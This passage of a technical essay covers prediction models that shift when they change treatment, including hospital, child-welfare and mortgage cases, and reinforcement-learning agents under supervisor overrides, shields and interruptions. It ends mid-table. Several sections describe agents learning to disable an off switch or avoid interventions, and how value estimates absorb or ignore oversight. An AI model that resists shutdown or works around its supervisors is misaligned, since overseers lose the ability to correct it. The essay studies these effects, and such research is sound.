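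Another program in the comparison learned readable if-then rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals probably admitted these patients at once, perhaps straight to intensive care. People with asthma probably also noticed breathing trouble earlier and sought help sooner.

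These two explanations have different consequences. If hospitals had followed the rule and sent asthma patients home, the patients would have lost the intensive care but would still have come in early, so their death rate would have risen only to the extent that intensive care had been keeping it low. An experiment could separate the two effects, but Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care just to collect better data is usually unethical.

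The standard accuracy test, which checks a model's predictions on patients held back from training, could not reveal the error. The held-back patients had received the same kind of care as the others, so those with asthma also died less often than average, and the rule that predicted lower risk for them made the predictions more accurate.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients of whom about 11% had died, and fitted a newer kind of model that adds up a separate, readable curve for each feature. It had the highest AUC of the five methods they compared, 0.858, but it still contained the asthma error. Its curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the first project had not noticed. They suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care.

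The researchers on the original project decided against using the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct its asthma weight by hand. They knew ways to fix the asthma error in the neural networks too, but they worried about errors they hadn't thought to look for. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The asthma case is therefore a near miss. The researchers stopped the model before it could remove a safeguard, and nobody measured how many patients the rule would have harmed.

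### Risk as observed and risk without treatment

The asthma rule was correct about one quantity and wrong about another. Let $X$ be what a hospital knows about a patient, let $T$ be 1 if the patient is treated and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. Let $Y^1$ be the patient's outcome with treatment and $Y^0$ the outcome without it. The records contain only one of these two outcomes for each patient.

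An ordinary model estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, the expected outcome under current practice. Somebody deciding whether to withhold treatment needs $\mathbb{E}[Y^0 \mid X]$, the expected outcome if the patient goes without. Let $\pi(X)$ be the share of patients like this one who receive the treatment. If chance alone decides which of them do, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^0 \mid X] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \pi(X)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[Y^0 \mid X] - \mathbb{E}[Y^1 \mid X]\big)$$

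The ordinary model understates the untreated risk by the share of patients treated times the benefit of treatment. Suppose 20% of asthma patients would die without intensive care and 5% die with it, and 90% receive it. The recorded death rate is then 6.5%, which is well below the average for all patients and 13.5 percentage points below the untreated risk. The error is largest for the patients the hospital protects most reliably and effectively. The same calculation gives the error for the reviewed command after the reviewer leaves. Her 95% catch rate times the 9.8 that a perfect reviewer would add is 9.31.

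*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) finds that institutions mostly use models of $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, fitted to all past cases regardless of any intervention. Such a model becomes inaccurate if, for example, a pilot programme that helped some people in the data ends or expands. Counterfactual risk models, which predict the outcome without treatment, $\mathbb{E}[Y^0 \mid X]$, or with it, $\mathbb{E}[Y^1 \mid X]$, should stay accurate because they don't depend on how many people are treated. They can still fail if the change in the programme also affects how people behave, as in the Lucas critique, because then $Y^0$ changes.

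One can estimate $\mathbb{E}[Y^0 \mid X]$ by fitting a model only to untreated patients. This requires overlap, meaning that some patients of every kind went untreated, and $X$ must include everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. The second condition is doubtful in a hospital, because doctors can see how ill a patient looks and $X$ may not record it. The few asthma patients who missed intensive care may have been the mildest cases, in which case a model fitted to them would still understate the danger.

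### Calls to a child welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. An investigation can lead to help for the family, which can prevent further reports. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) used records of more than 30,000 calls, each with over 1,000 features, to predict whether somebody would report the family again within six months. They fitted an ordinary model to all the calls and a counterfactual model to only the calls that did not lead to an investigation.

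They first compared both models' predictions with what had actually happened. The ordinary model looked well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the families it rated at 30% risk were reported again, and likewise at other levels. The counterfactual model seemed to overestimate risk, but even an accurate one would have seemed to, because it predicts what would happen without an investigation and many of the families had been investigated. On the uninvestigated calls alone, the two models did about equally well, but those calls are not representative of all calls.

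Coston and colleagues therefore estimated the untreated risk across all $n$ calls with a method called doubly robust estimation:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{s}_0(X_i) + \frac{1-T_i}{1-\hat{\pi}(X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat{s}_0(X_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $\hat{s}_0$ is the counterfactual model's prediction and $\hat{\pi}$ is the estimated chance of an investigation. The sum starts from the predicted risk for every call and corrects it with the errors observed on uninvestigated calls. If workers investigate 80% of calls of some kind, each uninvestigated call of that kind counts five times, for itself and for the four investigated calls it represents. The result is reliable if either the risk model or the model of which calls get investigated is correct. By this measure, the counterfactual model was well calibrated and the ordinary one underestimated risk.

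They also tested the methods on 100,000 simulated cases for which they knew the outcome both with and without treatment. Treatment removed 90% of the risk, and 55% of cases received it. The bad outcome occurred in 17% of cases but would have occurred in 40% without treatment. Under the usual evaluation, which compares predictions with observed outcomes, the ordinary model wrongly appeared better. The doubly robust model came closest to the truth.

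Nobody knows the untreated outcomes for the real calls, so Coston and colleagues compared the models with social workers' later decisions. The ordinary model rated a larger share of uninvestigated families as high-risk than of families whose children social workers later placed outside the home. Call workers investigate about half of all calls. Choosing that half by the ordinary model's scores would have missed nearly half of the calls that ended in a placement, compared with 27% for the counterfactual model. In predicting placement, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the counterfactual model had 0.62. This is good evidence against the ordinary model if social workers judge risk reasonably well. It is weaker evidence for the counterfactual model, since 0.62 is a modest score.

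The same mistake can make a sound model look unfair. In an example by Coston and colleagues, everyone who receives tutoring passes an exam, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor appears to raise more false alarms about boys. In the Allegheny data, the counterfactual model seemed poorly calibrated by race under the usual evaluation because workers had investigated more of the calls about black families. It was well calibrated for both black and white families under the doubly robust evaluation.

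This study looked at past calls. As with asthma, no protection was actually lost, but it would have been if call workers had begun to skip investigations because of the ordinary model's scores.

Courts can make the opposite error when protections are introduced after the data was collected. Many American judges use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* that scores ignoring recent reforms can produce "zombie predictions" that overestimate risk. Some defendants now receive services that make rearrest less likely, and bail reforms have reduced pretrial detention, which itself leads to some later arrests. A judge who trusts a score based on old data may jail people who would have done well on release.

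### Loans with less screening

A lender who keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower defaults, so she has reason to check things that the application form doesn't record, such as whether the borrower's job is secure or an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Securitisation, in which lenders sell their loans to investors, changes this. Investors can verify a credit score but not a loan officer's impressions, so they pay nothing extra for careful checks. About 30% of new subprime loans, which are made to riskier borrowers, were securitised in 1997, and almost 85% in 2006.

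Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score, but 80 of them have a 5% chance of defaulting and the other 20 have a 50% chance. A careful loan officer rejects 15 of the risky 20, and about 7.6% of her 85 loans default. If she stops checking and approves everyone, the rate rises to 14%, even though the applicants and the variables that a default model uses are the same. Intensive care improved the outcomes of patients in the data, whereas the loan officer kept most of the risky borrowers out of the data.

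*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009) looked for this effect in securitised subprime loans issued between 1997 and 2006. Rajan, Seru and Vig fitted a logistic regression to the loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of new loans on average. The regression used the borrower's credit score, the loan's size relative to the house's value, the interest rate, the type of loan and how fully the borrower had documented income and assets to predict default within two years. They then used the same regression to predict defaults on loans issued from 2001 to 2006, when the securitised share averaged about 70%.

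The equation predicted too few defaults in each of those years. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than predicted. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points for the next two years. It includes versions that Rajan and colleagues refitted each year, and versions that they also gave the later change in house prices, which forecasters could not have known at the time.

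| Loans issued in | Fitted to 1997–2000 | Refitted each year | Refitted, with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Falling house prices clearly explain part of the error for these two years. They can't explain it for loans issued up to 2004, because national prices did not fall within two years of those loans being issued. Rajan and colleagues have further reasons to blame the loss of screening. When they fitted the model to the earliest years and tested it on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation had grown much, the average error was close to zero. In 2001 and 2002, the errors for poorly documented loans did not differ significantly from those for other loans, but from 2003 on they were larger for poorly documented loans, where a loan officer's own checks matter most. Lenders also came to set interest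 rates more mechanically. The credit score and relative loan size explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), states more sharply that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics reported to investors, even when other information indicated a worse borrower.

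In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) doubt that securitisation is the main cause of default models' failures. They studied millions of mortgages of all kinds issued between 2004 and 2016 and found that the models also failed on loans made after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. Both logistic regressions and machine-learning models failed. In their view, the link between a borrower's characteristics and later shocks, such as a fall in house prices, changes over time. Training on a mixture of good and bad years made the logistic regressions more stable but did little to stabilise the machine-learning method they tried.

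Their result means that a model's failure on later loans is not, by itself, evidence that lenders had stopped screening. The comparison by documentation is better evidence, because both kinds of borrower lived largely in the same areas and so faced similar house prices and unemployment. Lost screening probably explains some of the error, but the exact amount is unknown. The 6.1 points left for 2006 may be an underestimate, since refitting on recent loans captures part of the decline in screening. This is the only one of these cases in which a safeguard did weaken, and it weakened gradually, through many lenders' separate decisions.

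### Accurate models that do harm

Using a prediction model may itself change the treatment policy behind the model's training data. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to reserve the treatment for patients with the best chance of living another six months. A model fitted to its records predicts longer survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, so they keep the treatment and patients with fast-growing tumours lose it, even though radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours.

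An example shows why an accuracy check would miss the harm. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and with treatment 70% of the slow-tumour patients and 40% of the fast-tumour patients survive six months. The model's AUC is then about 0.65. If the fast-tumour patients are not treated, only 20% of them survive. This widens the survival gap between the groups from 30 points to 50 and raises the AUC to about 0.75. The model seems to have improved, even though 20 more of every hundred fast-tumour patients die within six months.

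van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a treatment helps both of two groups, everyone used to receive it, and doctors now withhold it from the group with the worse forecast. The AUC then stays the same or rises. In their simulations, harm of this kind did not require unusually strong treatment effects. The opposite also happens. If doctors begin giving an effective drug to high-risk patients who previously went without, fewer of them fall ill and the AUC drops, so a hospital might abandon a model that was saving lives. van Amsterdam and colleagues raise this possibility for disappointing results such as those of a widely used sepsis model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside test. The model may also simply be poor.

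Checking calibration works better here. The model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived, so the hospital would notice the harm if its patients had not changed in other ways. Under a second theorem, a model can be well calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changed no treatment in a way that affected outcomes. However, researchers check calibration much less often than the AUC. A hospital that noticed the gap might also refit the model to the new data. The model would then correctly forecast 20%, and the lower figure would seem to justify withholding the treatment.

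*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a feedback loop involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose doctors don't offer ECMO to patients whose forecast chance of survival is below 10%, and this group includes stem-cell transplant recipients. Their survival may worsen because they no longer receive ECMO, and if the machines improve, doctors won't be able to tell from the records whether these patients could now benefit. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Those patients may be unusual, though, because their doctors may have had particular reasons for hope.

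The radiotherapy and ECMO cases are hypothetical, and the theorems cover only a simple setting, with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They show that an accurate model can still cause harm, but not how often this happens in hospitals. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment, and *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) addresses the harder problem of treatment decisions that recur over time. To find out whether using a model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a trial that gives it to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

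Where such a trial is impractical, a hospital can sometimes learn from changes in its own treatment rules. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) gives the example of a patient with a predicted risk of 12%, who is treated while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. Whether similar patients are treated therefore depends on when they are seen. The analysis must account for how earlier patients' outcomes help set the model and the threshold for later ones.

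## Which learning rules absorb a supervisor's overrides?

The counterfactual model in Allegheny County estimated the risk without an investigation by learning only from calls that nobody had investigated. Some reinforcement learning algorithms also keep the effect of intervention out of their estimates, without any special design. When a supervisor overrides an agent's action, these algorithms attribute the result to the action actually taken, so they estimate values as if the supervisor were absent. Other algorithms can learn from the same experience and arrive at values that include the effect of her overrides.

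### Chosen and executed actions

Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt analyse this difference in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a term to the usual model, $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which is the probability that action $a$ is executed. They call the agent's own policy $\pi$ the virtual policy. $\mathcal{P}_A$ defines a second policy, $\dot\pi$, which they call empirical because it describes the actions that are executed. The two policies are the same if nobody overrides the agent's actions.

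Because $\mathcal{P}_A$ depends on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who tests the policy in simulation or inspects a neural network before letting the agent proceed, as well as a filter on single actions. It can also represent changes that have no safety purpose, such as damage to a robot's motors.

The agent sees which action ran. Suppose action $a$ ran in state $s$, brought reward $r$ and led to state $s'$. Each algorithm then moves its stored estimate $Q(s,a)$ a small step towards a target, and only the target differs:

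$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)$$

$$\text{Virtual Sarsa:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s',b), \quad b \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

$$\text{Empirical Sarsa:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s',b), \quad b \sim \mathcal{P}_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')$$

Q-learning uses the highest estimate available in the next state, whatever the agent does there. Sarsa learns from a sequence of state, action, reward, next state and next action. Its virtual form draws the next action from the agent's policy, even if the supervisor replaces that action. Its empirical form uses the action that was actually taken. The two forms are identical when there are no overrides, so the original algorithm doesn't specify which one to use.

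The supervisor appears only in the third target, and three short proofs follow from this. Proposition 2 concerns the values at which Q-learning comes to rest, which satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_b Q(s',b)$$

This equation contains no $\mathcal{P}_A$. It is identical to the equation for the best achievable values in a world without overrides, so its solution is those values. Proposition 3 covers virtual Sarsa. For any fixed policy, the virtual Sarsa equation is the ordinary equation for that policy's value without overrides. If the policy also always picks the action with the highest value, then by a standard theorem it is the best policy for the world without overrides, and its values are again the Q-learning values.

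Replacing $\mathcal{P}_A$ with $\dot\pi$ in the third equation, as Proposition 4 does, gives the ordinary equation for the value of $\dot\pi$. Empirical Sarsa therefore estimates the value of the policy as the supervisor has altered it. This estimate is correct as long as she keeps altering the policy in the same way.

Even empirical Sarsa accounts only for overrides of later actions, not for an override of the current one. $Q(s,a)$ is the value of $a$ once it has run, and the agent picks the action with the highest $Q$ as though that action were certain to run.

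### A shortcut under supervision

Suppose an agent reaches a fork. The long way gives a reward of 6. The shortcut leads to a place where the agent can dash, for a reward of 10, or wait, for a reward of 2. Either action ends the episode, and $\gamma = 1$. A supervisor at the end of the shortcut turns 90% of dashes into waits.

Every dash that runs pays 10. The log records an overridden dash as a wait, which pays 2. All three algorithms therefore learn that dashing is worth 10 and waiting 2, and at the end of the shortcut all of them would choose to dash. They disagree one step earlier, about the value of taking the shortcut. Q-learning uses the higher of the two numbers, 10. Virtual Sarsa also arrives at 10 once the agent stops experimenting. While the agent still picks at random one time in ten, it chooses to dash 95% of the time and the estimate is 9.6. Empirical Sarsa averages over what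 really happens after the agent chooses to dash:

$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$$

| | Estimate for the shortcut | Route chosen | Pay with the supervisor | Pay after she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | 10 | Shortcut | 2.8 | 10 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 2.8 | Long way | 6 | 6 |

With the supervisor present, the Q-learning estimate is 7.2 too high, and an agent that uses it earns 3.2 less per trip than it would on the long way. After she leaves, the Q-learning estimate is exactly right and the empirical Sarsa estimate is 7.2 too low. An agent that uses the Sarsa estimate then earns 4 less per trip because it avoids a shortcut that has become safe.

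If the supervisor overrides a share $m$ of the dashes, the shortcut is worth $10 - 8m$, which is more than the long way only when $m$ is below one half. If she goes from overriding 90% of them to 60%, the shortcut's true value rises from 2.8 to 5.2, but the long way is still better. An agent that keeps learning with empirical Sarsa can adapt to a larger change, but only if it still tries the shortcut occasionally.

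### Interruptible agents

The central result comes from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) and predates the modified-action process. *Safely Interruptible Agents* studies how a human operator could repeatedly stop a learning agent without changing what it learns about its task. Its example is a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it back inside. The robot gets no reward when this happens, so it has a reason to stay inside, although nobody meant to teach it that.

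Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to make the choices that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa lacks it. They also gave a modified version that has it, Safe Sarsa, which uses the same target as virtual Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result from interruptions to overrides of any kind.

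Orseau and Armstrong thought agents should account for some interruptions. If an operator shuts a robot down at two o'clock every morning, for example, the robot should plan to finish delicate work beforehand. They also warned that deleting interrupted runs from the data would probably introduce its own bias, as the clean-up script did in the reviewed-command example.

Whether a learning rule absorbs a supervisor's overrides depends on whether the supervisor affects the next action in the rule's target. Researchers first explained the split between Q-learning and Sarsa by whether the algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it learns about the policy it follows. Jan Leike and colleagues gave this explanation when they saw Sarsa, which is on-policy, and Q-learning, which is off-policy, behave differently in small test worlds. But Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy, and it learns the same values as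 Q-learning.

### Four algorithms and a simulated check

Langlois and Everitt tested the theory in a small environment where the supervisor's decision depends on how the agent behaves elsewhere. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of what it chose. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the scoring adds 1 point in either place. When the agent reaches reality, the supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, she aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3 points.

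The three algorithms were compared with an evolution strategy, which tries whole policies and keeps the changes that raise the total reward. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its runs. The averages in the last two columns follow from the payoffs.

| | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average with supervisor | Average without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | 2.8 |
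| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Q-learning predicts a reward of 2.8 but receives −2.6, and further training does not close the gap. At the start of training, the first three algorithms chose reality and completed the task honestly because of how the program broke ties, and they received close to 2. Their reward then fell as they learned. Empirical Sarsa learned to predict the abort in reality and stayed in the simulation, but it still exploited the flaw in whichever environment it was in. The evolution strategy needed far more experience but found the policy with the highest reward.

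Two further worlds show that absorbing overrides can be useful or harmful. In one, a supervisor may permanently stop the agent unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which random moves replace 90% of its own. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The result for virtual Sarsa is less certain in the off-switch world, where individual runs wavered between disabling the switch and leaving it alone, perhaps because the learning rate was fixed.

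Some training objectives reward an agent for avoiding overrides. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) adds that an agent can avoid them without learning to do its task.

### When Q-learning absorbs the safeguard too

Q-learning can learn the value of dashing only if the supervisor lets some dashes happen. If she blocks all of them, the estimate for dashing stays at its initial value. With an initial value of 0, the agent values the shortcut at 2, the reward for waiting. It takes the long way, and after the supervisor leaves it loses 4 per trip, just as the agent trained with empirical Sarsa does. With an initial value of 20, it keeps taking the shortcut and earning 2.

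The convergence proof therefore assumes that every action runs infinitely often in every state, which is the overlap condition again. Occasional random choices normally satisfy it, but a supervisor can cancel those choices too. Orseau and Armstrong handled this by letting some interruptions fail. In one of their schedules, an interruption at step $t$ takes effect with probability $1 - c/\log t$, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, about 7% of the operator's commands to stop would still fail after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes failures rarer but learning slower, and a developer whose supervisor prevents disasters may not want any commands to fail. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates the overlap condition for several agents learning at once.

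Empirical Sarsa needs a further condition, because its equations sometimes have no solution. Langlois and Everitt construct a case with three actions and $\gamma = 0.9$. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. The supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the agent is certain to choose action 3. As long as the agent sometimes chooses something else, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should always choose it. Once it always does, the supervisor intervenes and the value of action 3 drops to $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$. The agent should then stop choosing it, so no policy is consistent with its own values.

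The proofs also assume that the algorithm keeps a separate value estimate for each action in each state. A neural network uses the same parameters for all of these estimates, so they may combine what it learned about dashing with what it learned about waiting.

The largest restriction on these results is that they apply only to overrides. Suppose the supervisor instead lets every dash run, but takes back 8 of the 10 points in 90% of cases. A dash then earns 2.8 on average, so Q-learning, virtual Sarsa and empirical Sarsa all value the shortcut at 2.8, and all three are wrong once she leaves. The same happens if she lets the agent dash and then repairs the consequences. All three algorithms learn values from the rewards and dynamics, so those values absorb a safeguard that changes either one.

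### Which action goes into the log

An override becomes part of the dynamics if the log stores the action the agent chose, as with the shield described earlier. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would then learn to avoid the whisky. This works only if the override depends on what the policy does in the current state, and the overrides of the supervisor who ran simulations did not.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists four ways to record a replaced action. The table applies each to the shortcut for a Q-learning agent. Where there is a penalty, the agent loses 1 point per override.

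| What the log stores for an overridden dash | Dash | Wait | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dash and the reward received | 2.8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| The dash and the reward minus the penalty | 1.9 | 2 | 2 |
| The wait and the reward received | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Both the penalised dash and the wait | 1.9 | 2 | 2 |

The same algorithm, supervisor and trips thus produce estimates of 2, 2.8 or 10, depending on a line in the logging code. The penalty also switches the agent's preference at the end of the shortcut from dashing to waiting.

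Guidance for engineers differs on which action to store. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action, because otherwise it assigns outcomes to actions that never ran. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that on-policy methods have to store the chosen action, and that the agent then in effect learns in an environment protected by the filter. Both approaches are reasonable for different predictions. A critic trained on chosen actions correctly predicts what follows a choice while the filter is on, but the executed action is the better record for predicting what a dash does without the filter.

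*FAITH* (2026), a method for controlling humanoid robots and other complex machines, absorbs the filter's overrides by design. It updates the policy using the probabilities of the actions the policy proposed and the returns the robot earned with the filter on. The filter stays on after training, so the value estimates match the conditions the robot operates under.

Many robot filters replace every unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, prove that if a critic scores the proposed actions, all proposals that the filter maps to the same safe action have the same true value. This holds even if one proposal is slightly unsafe and another is disastrous. Because unsafe actions never run, the critic has no data on how such proposals would differ without the filter. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in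 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this can stop learning if the filter erases the differences between actions across much of their range early in training. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the same lack of information for the policy, which gets little indication of how to avoid the next intervention.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed action and the safe one. In the Koopman experiments on balancing a pole on a cart, one run in ten still stalled when the designers combined this penalty with a critic of executed actions, and none stalled with a critic of proposed actions. The penalty steers the agent towards safe proposals, but it measures distance from the safe set, which may have little to do with how much harm an action would cause. A critic trained on it therefore still can't predict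 what would happen without the filter.

### Critics and group baselines in language models

Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods rather than Q-learning or Sarsa. These methods adjust the policy directly according to the advantage. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) takes its baseline from a critic, and GRPO from the group's average score. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO, and that interest in critics has recently returned. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method with a critic helped train the open model GLM-5.2.

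The theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa don't cover methods that search directly for a policy, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt ran one small test with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. The agent chose among three options that gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the environment favoured whichever options the policy made least likely. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the first option and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to mislead the environment and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices between the first two options and averaged −0.54, the worst result. Langlois and Everitt left a precise explanation to later work.

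The baselines belong with empirical Sarsa. A PPO critic receives only the state, not the action, and learns to predict the returns that follow. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues, the critic's target is the complete observed return. If an agent always chose to dash at the end of the shortcut, its returns would average 2.8, and the critic would learn that value. The critic can't separate the dashes that ran from those the supervisor replaced, because its input doesn't show which were replaced.

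Markgraf and colleagues prove that, for a policy that samples its actions and a critic that values states, the updates are identical at every step whether the filter that overrides actions is counted as part of the environment or part of the policy. The states and rewards are the same either way, and both descriptions use the probability of the proposed action. The proof covers simple relatives of PPO and leaves out PPO's own refinements, but PPO uses the same kind of critic.

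When a model works through tools, the record alternates between text the model wrote and text the environment returned, which would include any notice that a filter had blocked a command. Hou and colleagues skip the environment's text when they calculate advantages, and link the value at the end of one command directly to the value at the start of the next. The filter still affects the value estimates, because the critic's estimate at the end of a command has to forecast everything that follows, including whether the filter blocks the command.

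A critic that has absorbed a supervisor can also slow the adjustment after she leaves, even if training continues. PPO computes advantages partly from observed returns and partly from the critic's own forecasts, and a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the mixture. Suppose the agent has settled on the long way, so the critic values the fork at 6 and the end of the shortcut at 2.8. The supervisor leaves, and the agent happens to take the shortcut, dashes and earns 10. The advantage of having taken the shortcut is

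$$(1-\lambda)(2.8 - 6) + \lambda(10 - 6) = 7.2\lambda - 3.2$$

This is positive only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.44. With a smaller $\lambda$, the update makes the shortcut less likely even though it has just yielded 10, until the critic catches up. In long tasks the observed return can have very little weight. In the three settings that Wei and colleagues compare, its weight at the first step is about 0.51, 0.14 and almost zero. Hou and colleagues use the setting with 0.51.

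The critic's starting point also matters. *Li²SAO* (2026), which builds on the method of Hou and colleagues, notes that an untrained critic is badly calibrated at first, and therefore pretrains its critic on a large amount of data. If developers collect that data before they change a safeguard, the critic starts with values learned under the old safeguard.

Whether a critic counts as quick to adapt depends on what it is compared with. Hou and colleagues trained a model on a writing task and changed the style that the judge rewarded twice during training. They compared their critic with a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards. After each change, rewards recovered faster and settled higher with the critic, since the moving average still contained rewards from the previous phase. They updated the critic twice for every policy update, which probably helped. The critic was still being trained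 when the judging rules changed, so the test gives no evidence about a critic that has stopped learning.

GRPO compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, so it stores no value estimate that could become outdated. Suppose half of a group of 16 attempts take the supervised shortcut and average 2.8, while the other half take the long way and earn 6 each. The group average is 4.4, so the shortcut has an average advantage of −1.6 and the policy learns to avoid it. If the supervisor left at this point, the next evenly split group would average 8 and the shortcut would have an advantage of +2. But if she leaves after the policy has stopped taking the shortcut, all 16 attempts earn 6 and have zero advantage, so further training doesn't reveal that the shortcut now earns 10.

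## What happens when a shield is removed after training?

Several research groups have trained agents behind a shield and then measured their performance with the shield off. Most of the agents did far worse than before, and many did worse than agents trained without one. A few kept most of their performance, usually because their training had taught them about the actions the shield blocked.

Switching off a shield can expose two different errors. Write $J_{\text{on}}$ for a trained agent's average score with the shield, $J_{\text{off}}$ for the same agent's score without it, and $J_0$ for the score of an agent that trained and works without a shield. Then

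$$\text{forecast error} = J_{\text{on}} - J_{\text{off}}, \qquad \text{policy loss} = J_0 - J_{\text{off}}$$

When a shield is removed, the forecast error is the amount by which a previously correct value estimate becomes too high. The policy loss is the return the agent loses because of habits it learned behind the shield. When the coding agent from the first example lost its reviewer, its estimate was 9.31 too high, but its policy loss was only 6 per job, because even the best policy without a reviewer earns 6. The experiments below measure the policy through scores, wins or collisions. They don't compare a critic's predictions with the returns after removal, so we can only infer the forecast error.

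### Snake with and without a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) described a shield that can act either before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions (also known as an action mask), or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested shields on a two-player version of Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. The agent picks a corridor at each crossing. Before the agent reaches a crossing, the shield calculates each corridor's risk of a collision within the next several steps, assuming the agent then plays as safely as possible, and blocks the corridors that are too risky. A strict shield blocked any corridor with a risk above 1%, and a permissive one allowed risks up to 50%.

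Könighofer and colleagues trained agents with deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network. The agent received 10 points for an apple, 100 for a win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. These rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent, which meant getting dangerously close. Some agents had what the researchers call an informed shield, which also deducts 100 points for every action it blocks. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

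| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without | Average reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
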